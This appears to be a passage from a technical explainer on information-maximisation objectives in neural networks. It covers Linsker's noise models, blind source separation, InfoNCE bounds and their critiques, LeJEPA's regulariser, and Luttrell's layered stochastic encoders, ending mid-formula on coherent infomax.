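Noise can also determine whether neurons should repeat one another. In Linsker's *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise of variance B, and the inputs are Gaussian too. The information rate is then half the logarithm of a determinant, and for two output neurons it comes to

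R = ½ log₂ [1 + (s₁ + s₂)/B + s₁s₂(1 − ρ²)/B²]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the variances of the two neurons' signals before noise, and ρ is the correlation between the signals. Each neuron's squared weights must add up to 1. Without such a limit, the weights could grow until the noise no longer mattered, and R would have no maximum, just as output variance has no maximum under Hebb's rule.

When B is large, the term with B² is negligible and only the total variance matters. Both neurons should then carry the signal with the greatest variance, because averaging two noisy copies gives a more accurate reading than one copy does. When B is small, the term with B² dominates. That term is zero when the signals are identical, so the neurons should carry different signals.

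The two inputs from the Oja example, each with variance 2 and with a covariance of 1, show the change in detail. Let δ be the angle between the two neurons' lists of weights, drawn as arrows. For a given δ, the best placement is symmetrical about the first principal component, and the expression in square brackets becomes

1 + (4 + 2 cos δ)/B + 3 sin²δ/B²

Setting its slope to zero gives cos δ = B/3. For noise variances of 3 or more, the best angle is zero, so the neurons duplicate each other. As the variance falls below 3, the best angle widens. It approaches a right angle as the noise vanishes, with each neuron carrying one of the inputs.

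| Noise variance B | Bits with identical weights | Bits with weights at right angles | Best angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0° |
| 1.5 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 60° (1.21 bits) |
| 0.1 | 2.97 | 4.21 | 88° |

Linsker calls this the trade-off between redundancy and diversity. He also studied rings of cells in which nearby inputs were correlated. He found that maximising information fixed how strongly the output cells should respond to coarse and fine patterns, but that many different sets of weights met this requirement and carried exactly the same amount of information. He added that his limit on the weights was "quite arbitrary".

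He dealt with both problems by changing the noise. He first added noise to every input line, so that larger weights amplified the noise as well as the signal, and the limit became unnecessary. He then made long connections noisier than short ones. The best weights now formed a compact pattern, with excitation in the centre and inhibition on either side, much like that of cells in the retina. He maximised mutual information throughout, but this pattern appeared only after he added the extra noise to long connections.

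A network can also maximise information without any outside calculation, at least in the linear Gaussian case. *Local Synaptic Learning Rules Suffice to Maximize Mutual Information* (Linsker, 1992) gives a rule with two alternating phases. A Hebbian rule changes the connections from the inputs while the network receives signal plus noise, and the same rule runs with its sign reversed while the network receives noise alone. The net change raises the output entropy and lowers the part due to noise. Each connection among the output cells needs two strengths, one for each phase, which is a demanding requirement for a real synapse.

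### Separating mixed signals

*An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1995) removed the noise and made the neurons nonlinear. Without noise, the weights have no effect on H(M|L), so maximising information means maximising the entropy of the output.

Consider one neuron with input x and output y = 1/(1 + e^−(wx+b)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Its output entropy equals the input entropy plus the average of ln|dy/dx|, and here dy/dx = wy(1 − y). Differentiating the logarithm gives the learning rule:

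Δw ∝ 1/w + x(1 − 2y)

Δb ∝ 1 − 2y

The 1/w term makes a small weight grow, so that the output varies. The other term shrinks the weight when large inputs push the output close to 0 or 1, where different inputs become hard to tell apart. At the best setting, the steep part of the curve lies where inputs are most common, and the outputs spread as evenly as possible between 0 and 1. This even spread is the continuous version of Linsker's equally probable regions.

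For a layer with a table of weights W and as many outputs as inputs, the same calculation gives

ΔW ∝ (Wᵀ)⁻¹ + (1 − 2y)xᵀ

The entropy of two outputs taken together is

H(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁; y₂)

so one way to raise it is to reduce the information that the outputs share. Suppose several microphones in a room each record a different mixture of the same voices. The voices are independent of one another but the recordings are not, and a layer that makes its outputs independent tends to recover the voices. Bell and Sejnowski separated mixtures of up to ten speakers this way. Principal component analysis can't do this in general, because it removes only correlations, and many mixtures of independent signals are uncorrelated.

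The method doesn't work on all signals. An earlier version, Bell and Sejnowski's *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation* (1994), notes that the result depends on matching the neurons' curves to the detailed shape of the input distribution. If the match is bad, raising the entropy of each output can increase the joint entropy more than reducing the information the outputs share. No method that relies only on independence can separate Gaussian sources, because rotating two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance gives another independent pair. The learning rule also isn't local, because it uses the inverse of Wᵀ, so updating each connection requires the strengths of all the others.

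### Two views and an estimate

For large networks and natural images, nobody can calculate the mutual information between input and output. The modern form of infomax therefore compares two views of the same item, such as two crops or two halves of a photograph. Each view goes through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding or representation. Training maximises an estimate of the mutual information between the two embeddings. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) points out that the mutual information between the embeddings can never exceed the information they jointly carry about the original image, so raising it also raises a lower bound on Linsker's objective.

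The change has practical advantages, because embeddings are much smaller than images. It also gives designers more control, because the embeddings can share only what the views share. For example, using crops with altered colours trains the network to rely less on colour than on shape.

The best-known estimate is InfoNCE, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. It needs a batch of K matching pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a critic f, a function that scores how well any x and y go together:

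I(X;Y) ≥ average of (1/K) Σᵢ log [ e^f(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ,yⱼ) ) ]

For each xᵢ, the critic must pick its true partner from all K candidates. Suppose K is 4 and the critic scores the true partner 2 and each of the others 0. The numerator is e² ≈ 7.39, the average in the denominator is (7.39 + 3)/4 ≈ 2.60, and the logarithm of their ratio is about 1.5 bits. A critic that scores all candidates equally gives 0 bits. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) first proved that InfoNCE is a lower bound on the true information, provided the pairs are independent of one another.

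Even with a perfect critic, the estimate can't exceed log₂ K bits for K candidates, which is 2 bits for four candidates and 7 bits for a batch of 128. An estimate of 20 bits would need a batch of at least a million. Poole and colleagues showed that other bounds can exceed this limit but vary greatly from batch to batch when the information is large, and they constructed a range of bounds between these extremes. The choice of formula is only part of the difficulty. David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved in 2018 that any lower bound on entropy that holds with high confidence, without assumptions about the distribution, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the size of the bound.

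One response is to estimate only the gradient of the information, the direction in which to move the weights, because training needs nothing else. *Mutual Information Gradient Estimation for Representation Learning* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that many functions can match the true information at a finite number of samples and still have quite different slopes. It estimates the gradient directly and uses it in Deep InfoMax, a system for learning from images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on the system's 64-number output reached 53.75%, against 43.17% for the best of the earlier estimators. On STL-10, a set of larger images, the figures were 44.89% and 34.44%. Better gradients helped this system, but they are useful only if the information is worth maximising.

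### When the true information cannot change

Tschannen and colleagues tested whether information explains the success of these methods. They cut each MNIST digit into 392-pixel top and bottom halves, and trained two encoders to maximise an estimate of the information that the halves' embeddings share. They then trained a linear classifier, with labels, to name the digit from the top half's embedding. For comparison, a linear classifier on the top half's pixels scored about 85%, and ordinary networks trained with labels scored about 94%. They used both InfoNCE and a second bound, NWJ, which has no ceiling at log₂ K, and averaged most results over 20 runs.

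One experiment used encoders that were invertible by construction. The exact pixels could always be recovered from the embedding, so the true mutual information was the same for every setting of the weights. If training had maximised the true mutual information, the gradient would have been zero and the weights would not have changed. Instead, the estimated mutual information and the classifier's accuracy both rose during training, and accuracy went above the 85% baseline.

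The critic's limitations probably explain this. It was bilinear, meaning that it could only multiply pairs of numbers, one from each embedding, weight the products and add them up. Such a critic can't use information encoded in a complicated form, so maximising the estimate pushed the encoders towards a simpler form, which also helps a linear classifier.

The researchers next trained the same kind of invertible encoder against a linear classifier, so that it made the digits as hard as possible to recognise. Accuracy fell well below the level reached on raw pixels, although the true information was still at its maximum. Similarly, a compressed image file contains everything in the picture, but a linear classifier would struggle to recognise a digit from its bits.

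They then tried encoders that could discard information. These began close to a copy of the input, which preserves everything. The researchers added the same faint random noise to both halves, so the views shared the noise as well as the digit, and a network that maximised the true information would have to keep both. Maximising the bounds instead led the encoders to lose information. They became steadily harder to invert during training, apparently because they suppressed part of the noise, while the estimate and the accuracy rose.

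Two further experiments separated the estimate from the quality of the features:

- **A tighter bound gave worse features.** A more flexible critic can bring the estimate closer to the true information. With the most flexible of three critics, NWJ reached its highest value, but the features barely beat raw pixels. The bilinear critic gave the lowest value and the best features.
- **Equal estimates gave unequal features.** The researchers trained two types of encoder to reach the same estimated information. A convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, gave clearly better features than a fully connected one of similar size, even though both scored about 94% when trained with labels.

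Halves of MNIST images are a small test, and a linear classifier favours one kind of representation. These limitations matter little for the experiment with invertible encoders, which holds the true information constant, so something else must have produced the improvement.

Tschannen and colleagues suggest that the methods are better understood as metric learning, which trains a network to place matching items closer together than non-matching ones, than as information maximisation. When both views share one encoder and the critic takes the dot product of their embeddings, InfoNCE equals an existing metric-learning loss, apart from constants. A simple critic, which is a defect if the goal is to estimate information, is then a sensible measure of similarity. Metric learning also explains why the choice of non-matching examples matters so much. Van den Oord's group found that speech features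 improved when these examples came from the same speaker. Choosing them this way breaks the independence that the proof of the bound requires, and Tschannen's team showed that the estimate can then exceed the true information.

### Constraints were always part of the principle

A defender of infomax can reply that nobody proposed maximising information alone. Linsker's 1987 statement includes constraints and noise, and in a later paper he describes the task as choosing from "a set of allowed input-output mappings". The constraints in his 1990 review include the kind of function each cell can compute, the reach of its lateral connections and the reliability of its signals. Tschannen's group acknowledge that Linsker discussed constraints from the beginning.

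The reply has merit because the noise in Linsker's model enters during processing. How a layer arranges its signals therefore affects how much information it passes on, and two invertible transformations can differ greatly. The encoders in the MNIST experiment lacked the noise that lets his principle distinguish between such transformations. From this point of view, a weak critic and a convolutional encoder are constraints like any others, and it is appropriate that they affected the result.

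But under this defence, if every invertible encoder has the same score, only the constraints can distinguish a good one from a bad one. In Linsker's work, the noise model determined that position mattered and outline didn't, and a penalty on long connections produced the centre-surround cells. He recognised that noise might be the wrong guide to which inputs count as similar, and suggested in 1990 that another criterion could be more useful biologically, but infomax provides no way to choose it.

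Infomax is a testable hypothesis about the brain because the constraints there are physical. Biologists can measure the length of connections and the noise in them, put the figures into the theory and check its predictions. In an artificial network, engineers choose the constraints, including the views, the architecture and the critic. They usually try several and keep whatever scores best on labelled images, much as Fatan Serj and colleagues chose their settings, and so specify much of the outcome themselves.

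### Objectives since 2025

Recent work on self-supervised learning has tried to replace such trial and error with a stated target for the embeddings. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) object that most theory in the field, much of it about mutual information, justifies methods after they have succeeded. They start from the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict the embedding of one view of an image from that of another. A network trained only to predict can collapse, giving every image the same embedding, which makes every prediction perfect but the embeddings useless. Earlier systems avoided collapse with tricks such as a slowly changing second copy of the network.

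LeJEPA replaces the tricks with one extra term:

loss = (1 − λ) × (spread among the views of one image) + λ × SIGReg

SIGReg measures how far a batch of embeddings is from an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. It projects the embeddings onto a few hundred random directions and compares each set of projections with a standard bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun chose this target because a designer may not know what the embeddings will be used for. If the cloud is stretched, a regularised linear classifier will always do worse on some task than it would with a round cloud of the same total variance. A linear classifier on the frozen features of a large LeJEPA network reached 79% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories.

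Although the formula is not written in terms of information, its structure is close to Linsker's. For a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the highest entropy, so SIGReg pushes the output entropy up. The other term reduces variation between views of the same image, which acts as the noise. Other researchers make such links explicit. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) interprets DINO, a widely used family of image models, as a form of infomax with two views that is protected against collapse only indirectly, by tricks found by experiment. The paper derives every term of its own method from a lower bound on information. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) likewise connects an entropy objective to a mutual-information bound.

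The first problem with the new target is checking whether embeddings meet it. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) looked for partly collapsed embeddings that would pass SIGReg's test for an isotropic Gaussian. They took batches of 256 embeddings with 64 dimensions, confined them to 48 of those dimensions and adjusted them to lower the SIGReg score. All of them passed. With only 32 dimensions, 90% still passed. Testing more random directions didn't help, because the limit comes from the number of samples. Confining the embeddings to 48 dimensions makes their variance differ between directions, with a variance of about 0.010 across directions. With 256 samples, chance alone produces about 0.008. A batch of 1,024 reduces the chance figure to 0.002, and SIGReg then detected the collapse.

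A high-entropy output can also be uninformative, like that of the channel that flips half its signals. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) proves that embeddings can approach a perfect isotropic Gaussian while the information shared between a context and its continuation falls to zero. SIGReg measures only the overall distribution of the embeddings, so the prediction term has to ensure that their variation reflects this shared information.

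Das and Chaudhari also argue that the two terms of LeJEPA conflict. Different views of an ambiguous image, such as one that falls between two breeds of dog, get embeddings that point in different directions. Shortening those embeddings reduces the disagreement, so the prediction term makes length depend on direction. The other term, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, in which length and direction are independent. The researchers replaced SIGReg with a term that controls the distributions of length and direction separately. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, SIGReg scored 78.9%, while the replacement scored 80.0% when it also enforced independence and 81.0% when it did not. On the full ImageNet, the final version, PolarReg, matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points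 higher.

This result is consistent with Balestriero and LeCun's theorem, which concerns the worst task anyone could set. Natural tasks are not the worst case, and other researchers have begun to change the target to suit the tasks they care about. *LeWorldModel* (2026) applied SIGReg to world models, which learn from video frames to predict what will happen after an action. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) then showed that, when there is little noise, the round target forces the embedding to give rare kinds of variation as much weight as common ones, and argued that a stretched cloud is better for planning. *UR-JEPA* (2026) argues that SIGReg spreads embeddings over every available dimension even if the data have a simpler structure, so it lets the designer specify the number of dimensions. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) uses a target in which the embeddings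 of sound and vision are correlated.

Balestriero and LeCun report that LeJEPA's training loss tracks its accuracy on ImageNet closely enough to choose among models without labels. But the loss depends on λ, which someone has to set, and Das and Chaudhari found that changing λ shifted accuracy on ImageNet-100 by up to 7.7 points.

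## How layers form, and what decides their structure

LeJEPA's loss is computed only from the embeddings that leave a network's last layer. Engineers decide how many layers come before it and how they connect. In general, an objective could reward the formation of layers, layers could arise as a by-product of optimising something else, or a designer could choose them before training. In the best-known cases, the designer chose the number of layers, and what each layer came to represent was a by-product.

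### Seven layers and some noise

Linsker's *From Basic Network Principles to Neural Architecture* (1986) simulated seven layers of cells, A to G. Each cell took a weighted sum of inputs from a patch of the previous layer, with most connections coming from near the middle of the patch. Layer A produced only random activity, uncorrelated between cells, much as a visual system might before birth.

Linsker trained one layer at a time and let it settle before he started on the next. Averaged over many inputs, his Hebb-type rule changes weight i at the rate

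k₁ + Σⱼ (Qᵢⱼ + k₂) wⱼ

where Qᵢⱼ is the covariance of inputs i and j, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. Each weight stops changing when it reaches a preset upper or lower limit.

In layer B, every weight reached its upper limit, so each cell averaged a patch of noise. Neighbouring cells had similar outputs because their patches overlapped. If two cells each average 100 inputs and share 50 of them, their outputs have a correlation of 0.5. Layer C received these correlated inputs, and its cells became contrast detectors, excited by the middle of their patch and inhibited by the outer part, or the reverse. The next three layers sharpened this pattern. In layer G, cells came to respond to edges or bars at a particular angle, although the network had never received an image.

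The rule passes the symmetry test, since Qᵢⱼ equals Qⱼᵢ, so every cell has an implicit objective:

half the variance of its output + k₁S + ½k₂S²

S is the total of the cell's weights. When k₂ is negative, the last two terms are highest at S = −k₁/k₂. If that total is too low for all the weights to be positive, some have to become negative, and these tend to be the weights on inputs at the edge of the patch, because those inputs correlate least with the rest. Nothing in layer B's objective refers to layer C. The orientation cells are a by-product of maximising much the same quantity six times, each time on the output of the previous round.

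Before training, Linsker fixed the number of layers, the order in which they were trained, the size and shape of the patches, the linear response of the cells, the limits on the weights, and the values of k₁ and k₂ for each layer. David MacKay and Kenneth Miller analysed the rule in 1990 and found that contrast cells emerge only for some values of k₁ and k₂.

### Encoding, decoding and the number of draws

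Linsker's layers develop without any signal about whether later layers can use their output. Stephen Luttrell, who worked at Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, instead wrote down an objective that can cover a whole chain of layers. *Stochastic Vector Quantisers* (Luttrell, 2010), which he wrote in 1999, sets out the basic unit. An encoder has M codes, which one can think of as M neurons. For an input x it gives each code y a probability p(y|x), then draws a code at random, as if one neuron had fired. A decoder receives only the code and guesses the input. The objective to minimise is

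D = average of |x − x′|²

where the decoder's guess x′ is a random pick from the inputs that could have produced the code. If r(y) is the mean of those inputs, the same quantity is

D = 2 × average of |x − r(y)|²

The best encoder then chooses the code with the nearest r(y). Engineers call this a vector quantiser and use it to compress data. It works badly when the data have many dimensions, because the number of codes grows exponentially. The usual remedy for images is to cut them into blocks and encode each separately, but somebody has to choose the blocks.

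Luttrell wanted the network to find the blocks. He let the encoder draw n codes independently from the same probabilities, and had the decoder average the n vectors r(y). This gives an upper bound in two parts, D ≤ D₁ + D₂, with

D₁ = (2/n) × average of Σ p(y|x) |x − r(y)|²

D₂ = (2(n − 1)/n) × average of |x − Σ p(y|x) r(y)|²

The sums run over all the codes. The two parts add up to twice the squared error of the averaging decoder. Their sum is only an upper bound on D because a decoder that treated every combination of codes separately could have a smaller error.

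D₁ is small when every code the encoder might draw decodes to a value close to the input. D₂ is small when the weighted average of the decoded values is close to the input, even if no single value is. For example, if the input is 0.4 and there are two codes, which decode to 0 and 1, an encoder that always sends the first code has a total error of 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, however many times it draws. If it instead sends the first code 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, the decoded values average 0.4, so D₂ is zero and D₁ is 0.48/n, where n is the number of draws. The total error is then 0.48 with one draw, which is worse than always sending the first code, but it falls to 0.24 with two draws and 0.048 with ten.

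With a single draw (n = 1), only D₁ counts, and the network becomes an ordinary vector quantiser. As n grows, D₂ dominates, and the network represents each input as a blend of many vectors. In Luttrell's simulations this always led to a kind of principal component analysis, with blending weights that cannot be negative and add up to 1. At intermediate values of n, different codes can represent different parts of the input.

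### Two circles

In Luttrell's main example, the data lie on two circles, like the tips of two clock hands of length 1 that move independently. The input lists the coordinates of both tips. A joint code stands for a combination of positions, such as the first hand near 3 and the second near 7, while a factorial code stands for a position of one hand, wherever the other points. To distinguish ten positions of each hand, a joint scheme needs 10 × 10 = 100 codes and a factorial scheme needs 10 + 10 = 20. For three hands, the numbers are 1,000 and 30.

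The smaller set of codes needs more draws. Luttrell (2015), in *Some Theoretical Properties of a Network of Discretely Firing Neurons*, gives the errors for codes with sharp borders, on a scale where a decoder that knows nothing scores 4. The 100 joint codes have an error of 0.13 after any number of draws, because the first draw already reveals everything the scheme can express. The 20 factorial codes have an error of

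4 − 3.87 × n/(n + 1)

which is 2.06 for one draw, 0.77 for five and 0.31 for twenty, and approaches the same 0.13. Each draw is equally likely to concern either hand. In five draws there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them concern the same one, and an even split is impossible, so the decoder's average always gives one hand too much weight.

This comparison allows the joint scheme five times as many codes. A network with a fixed number of codes faces a different choice, and here the sharp borders turn out to mislead. They imply that a network with 20 codes would go factorial from about seven draws. Luttrell, in *Self-Organised Factorial Encoding of a Toroidal Manifold*, lets the codes overlap, which is what the objective actually favours. When the number of draws is large, the error is then inversely proportional to it, and his formulas give these values for the error multiplied by the number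 of draws:

| Number of codes | Joint | Factorial |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.3 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The lines cross just below 12 codes. Above that, joint coding is better for any number of draws, because overlapping neighbours can be blended to pinpoint a position. A network with 20 codes would therefore not assign ten to each circle. The counts of 100 and 20 are how many codes the two schemes need for a given grid, and they don't predict which scheme the objective will select.

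With fewer than 12 codes, the number of draws determines how the codes cover the two circles. In *Self-Organising Stochastic Encoders*, Luttrell (1999) reports that with eight codes and five draws, each code covered a patch of each circle. With twenty draws, the codes split into two groups, and each code covered about half of one circle and all of the other.

The network learns to encode the two hands separately because it has few codes and many draws, even though no term in the objective rewards independence. If each of eight codes represents the positions of both hands (a joint code), they can distinguish fewer than three positions per hand. If each represents the position of only one hand (a factorial code), they can distinguish four. Since the hands' positions are independent, encoding them separately wastes nothing, and the decoder can combine the two if there are enough draws.

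Which code works best also depends on the shape of the data. On a flat sheet, a code for horizontal position alone leaves the vertical position anywhere along a strip, so the error from the missing coordinate is large. On the two circles, that strip closes into a loop, which keeps its points closer together. Luttrell found that factorial codes do better only when the data are curved in this way, though he expected their advantage to grow with the number of circles.

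Luttrell also applied the method to real signals, training 16 codes with 20 draws on an eight-channel heart recording from a pregnant woman. Some neurons came to respond to the mother's heartbeat and others to the foetus's, without labels for either. Some neurons had not settled when he stopped training.

### Training a chain of encoders

To build several layers, Luttrell feeds the first encoder's list of probabilities, one for each code, into a second encoder as its input. The second encoder tries to reconstruct that list, and so on up the chain. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors,

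s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + …

where D₁ and D₂ now stand for the total errors of the first and second encoders, and the designer sets the weights s. The later errors change the earlier layers as well. Luttrell calls this self-supervision, and he calculates it with the chain rule, just as backpropagation does. The network organises itself without labels, but its learning rule is not local.

His experiments used a row of 24 numbers that contained two identical humps, with centres four to eight places apart. A single encoder with 16 codes and 20 draws learned mostly codes for one hump each, plus a few for pairs. When he added a second encoder with equal weight, the codes for pairs disappeared. The second encoder receives the list (1, 0, 0, …) if one code takes all the probability, and (½, ½, 0, …) if two codes share it equally. It can reconstruct lists more accurately when the probability is spread out, so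 reducing its error leads the first encoder to use separate codes for the two humps.

With only three draws, a single encoder learned joint codes, each for a pair of humps at particular places. Luttrell then repeated the run with a second encoder, raising its weight relative to the first from 5 to 40 during training. This time, the first encoder's codes recorded the midpoint of each pair and ignored the distance between the humps, which he calls an invariant code. The first encoder had the same number of codes, number of draws and error formula in both runs. The data, the 2,000 updates and the schedule of step sizes were also the same, so the second encoder and its weight determined which information about the data the first encoder discarded.

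A chain of L encoders has 3L − 1 such settings: the number of codes and the number of draws for each encoder, and L − 1 relative weights. A chain of two has five, and the designer also chooses L. Luttrell presented the method in 1999 as a way to reduce the need for expert intervention. It does remove the need to choose blocks by hand, but the expert has to choose these settings instead, and their effect on the result is harder to foresee.

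A network can still find a good deal of structure within the limits its designer sets. In *Using Self-Organising Mappings to Learn the Structure of Data Manifolds*, Luttrell trained a chain of these mappings on signals with correlations at several levels. The chain first split the data into separate channels and then merged those that were correlated, which produced a tree that Luttrell had not specified. He did choose the number of stages at which channels could merge.

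### What the weights mean in bits

One way to justify the weights is to ask how many bits it takes to describe the state of the whole network. Luttrell (1997), in *A Unified Theory of Density Models and Auto-Encoders*, describes the last layer first, and then each earlier layer given the one after it. If a layer's reconstruction errors follow a bell curve with spread σ, the total is

cost = Σ (layer's error)/(4σ²) + cost of the last layer + a constant

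Each layer's weight is therefore proportional to 1/σ², so raising a weight from 5 to 40 means requiring a spread 2.8 times smaller.

The formula defines what a weight means but does not set its value. Luttrell holds every σ constant. If training could choose them, a hidden layer whose activity never changed would have an extremely short description, so the objective would favour a collapse like the one LeJEPA has to prevent. The objective's term for the last layer has a similar defect, since it is lowest when that layer uses only one code, and Luttrell usually omits it.

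If the code is a fixed function of the input and the model used for the description is perfect, describing the input and the code together takes H(X) bits, the entropy of the input, whichever code the network uses. The total length is therefore the same for good and bad codes, much as true mutual information was the same for all of Tschannen's invertible encoders. Some codes give shorter descriptions than others only when the model is restricted, for example to bell-curve errors with a fixed spread.

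Luttrell restricts the network to a tree, in which each parent neuron receives input only from its own group of children and the description treats separate groups as independent. He derives that minimising the total cost is then exactly equivalent to maximising the mutual information among the members of each group, summed over all the groups above the input.

In a simple example, four signals, a, b, c and d, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Signal b always equals a, and d always equals c, but the two pairs are independent. One parent receives a and c, the other receives b and d, and each can pass on only one bit. If the first parent passes on a and the second passes on d, their outputs share no information, and the description takes 4 bits. If they pass on a and b, their outputs share 1 bit, and the description takes only 3. Because the objective favours shorter descriptions, it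 makes each parent pass on information that the other also receives.

Infomax would lead to the opposite choice, because a and d together carry 2 bits about the input, while a and b carry only 1. Luttrell's objective is closer to the modern comparison of two views, and he points out that a method Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton published in 1992 is a special case of it.

### One layer at a time

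Training the whole chain together requires signals from later layers. Luttrell's 1997 report also describes a cruder procedure that trains the layers one at a time, in order. While a layer trains, the algorithm randomly replaces some of its codes with others to imitate the loss of detail that later layers will cause, so the layer learns codes that still work after these replacements. The last layer trains without replacements because no layer follows it. If the replacements are usually neighbouring codes, the result is close to Kohonen's map.

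Linsker's layers received no such information about later layers, yet they still produced a useful sequence. More recent evidence also suggests that later layers need not always send signals back. In 2019 Sindy Löwe, Peter O'Connor and Bastiaan Veeling divided an image network into modules and blocked all error signals between them. They trained each module to maximise its own InfoNCE estimate, and a classifier on the final features did slightly better than one on the same network trained as a whole. They had chosen the modules and their order beforehand, so the experiment tests a way to train an existing stack of layers rather than a way to form one.

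### Growing a network from one cell

In *Neural Networks Grown and Self-Organized by Noise* (2019), Guruprasad Raghavan and Matt Thomson start with a single cell and no layers. The cell divides repeatedly under programmed rules, and its descendants form one sheet of neurons and then a second sheet above it.

In the first sheet, neurons excite their near neighbours and inhibit those further away. Random noise is enough to set off patches of activity that travel across the sheet, like the waves that cross an animal's retina before its eyes open. Neurons in the second sheet compete to respond, and a Hebbian rule strengthens the winners' connections to the first-sheet neurons active at the time. Since neighbours in the first sheet fire together, each neuron in the second ends up connected to one compact patch of the first. Engineers call this arrangement a pooling layer and normally design it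 by hand.

Raghavan and Thomson varied the shape of the first sheet and disabled some of its neurons, and the patches still formed. They also found that the grown networks performed as well as hand-designed ones on MNIST digits, although MNIST is a weak test of the wiring. The waves give the next layer correlated inputs, as Linsker's layer B did.

The connections organised themselves, but the two sheets came from the rules for division. In 2020 Raghavan and Thomson, with Cong Lin, extended the approach to networks with any number of layers by stacking copies of a standard module. The researchers decided how many modules to stack, and waves passing from layer to layer organised the connections between them.

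### Charging for wires

Brains also have to balance the resources needed to grow and sustain their networks against the need to process information well (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2023). Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues tested the effect of this balance in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks* (2023).

They gave 100 artificial neurons fixed positions in a three-dimensional box. The network was recurrent, meaning that any neuron could connect to any other and activity could circulate, so it had no layers at the start. It had to remember the location of a goal during a delay and then choose the step that led towards it. Training minimised

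task error + γ × Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between two neurons, cᵢⱼ measures how easily signals can pass between them through the whole network, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers trained 1,000 such networks with various penalty strengths, and another 1,000 in which the penalty depended on the size of each weight but not on the length of the connection.

Among the networks that learned the task, those penalised for long connections were more modular, with dense connections inside groups and few between them. They were also more "small-world", meaning that neurons cluster locally but a few steps still link any pair. Neurons that carried similar information tended to sit near one another, and many responded to a mixture of the goal and the available choices. Researchers have reported all of these features in brains. Akarca suggested that such solutions "reflect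 the trade-offs between various forces imposed on them".

One of those forces was the task. The wiring penalty is zero when every weight is zero, so a network that minimised only the penalty would have no connections. Connections remain only because they reduce task error, which is calculated from correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty on physical wiring can shape structure, but these networks had a hand-written task objective throughout.

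In 2024 Cornelia Sheeran and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, found that spatial costs lead to a particular kind of modularity in both spiking and non-spiking networks. The weights are more orderly than in other modular networks, and the costs that the designers imposed largely explain them. Two networks with similar modularity scores can therefore be organised quite differently.

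### Good structure without a task

Modularity is a convenient measure of structure because it can be calculated from the connections alone, but a high score doesn't prove that the organisation is useful. In 2004, Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and Luís Amaral showed that networks with random connections can also score highly. Wiring length has a firmer basis as a measure, since wire takes up space and energy whatever the network does. It is a sensible way to choose between two networks that work equally well, but it can't be used alone, because a network with no wires would score best and do nothing.

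Reconstruction error avoids that problem, because a network has to preserve some information about its input to do well. But someone still has to decide which errors matter. Squared error depends on the units used. If one clock hand's coordinates are in millimetres and the other's are in centimetres, errors of the same physical size count 100 times as much for the first hand, and the network will devote most of its codes to that hand. Coding cost replaces the choice of units with a choice of σ for every layer.

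A measure that refers to no task is easiest to justify when the data consist of independent parts. A code that separates two heartbeats reflects the actual structure of the recording, and it would help with many tasks that nobody had in mind during training. But Luttrell's objective finds such parts only for some choices of the number of codes and the number of draws, and it can also favour codes that discard part of the data. His invariant encoder, for example, scores well on its own measure but is useless for any task that requires the distance between the two humps.

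## Giving each neuron its own goal

Linsker's infomax and Luttrell's reconstruction error both score a layer as a whole. A designer can instead score each neuron separately, so that each neuron's updates need only the signals that reach it. But neurons with the same inputs and goal tend to learn the same thing.

The two inputs from the Oja example show why. When the noise variance B is 0.1, two neurons carry 4.21 bits together if their weights are at right angles, but only 2.97 if their weights are identical. A single neuron with weights of length 1 carries

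½ log₂(1 + s/B)

bits, where s is the variance of its signal. This is highest, at 2.48 bits, when s is 3, so every neuron that maximises its own information arrives at the weights (0.71, 0.71), or the same weights with their signs reversed. In the better arrangement for the pair, each neuron carries only 2.20 bits, so neither will move towards it.

SAILnet has inhibitory connections that make its neurons less likely to fire together. More generally, a neuron needs some signal besides the data if its goal depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

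### Rewarding agreement with context

In the 1990s, Jim Kay and William Phillips gave each neuron two kinds of input: driving input, which carries the data, and context, which comes from elsewhere in the network. Their principle, coherent infomax, rewards a neuron for passing on information that the two inputs share. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues, 2015) lists this among the principle's four aims. The output may also carry some information found only in the driving input, but it should carry as little as possible of what is found only in the context and waste little capacity on noise.

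Suppose the driving input is a smudged letter and the context comes from neurons that have processed the rest of the word. Marks that fit the word are probably part of the letter, and the others may be dirt. Relevance can therefore be tested without labels, by checking whether the input agrees with its context.

Write D for the driving input, C for the context and Y for the output. The score is

[I(Y;D) − I(Y;D|C)] + φ I(Y;D|C)

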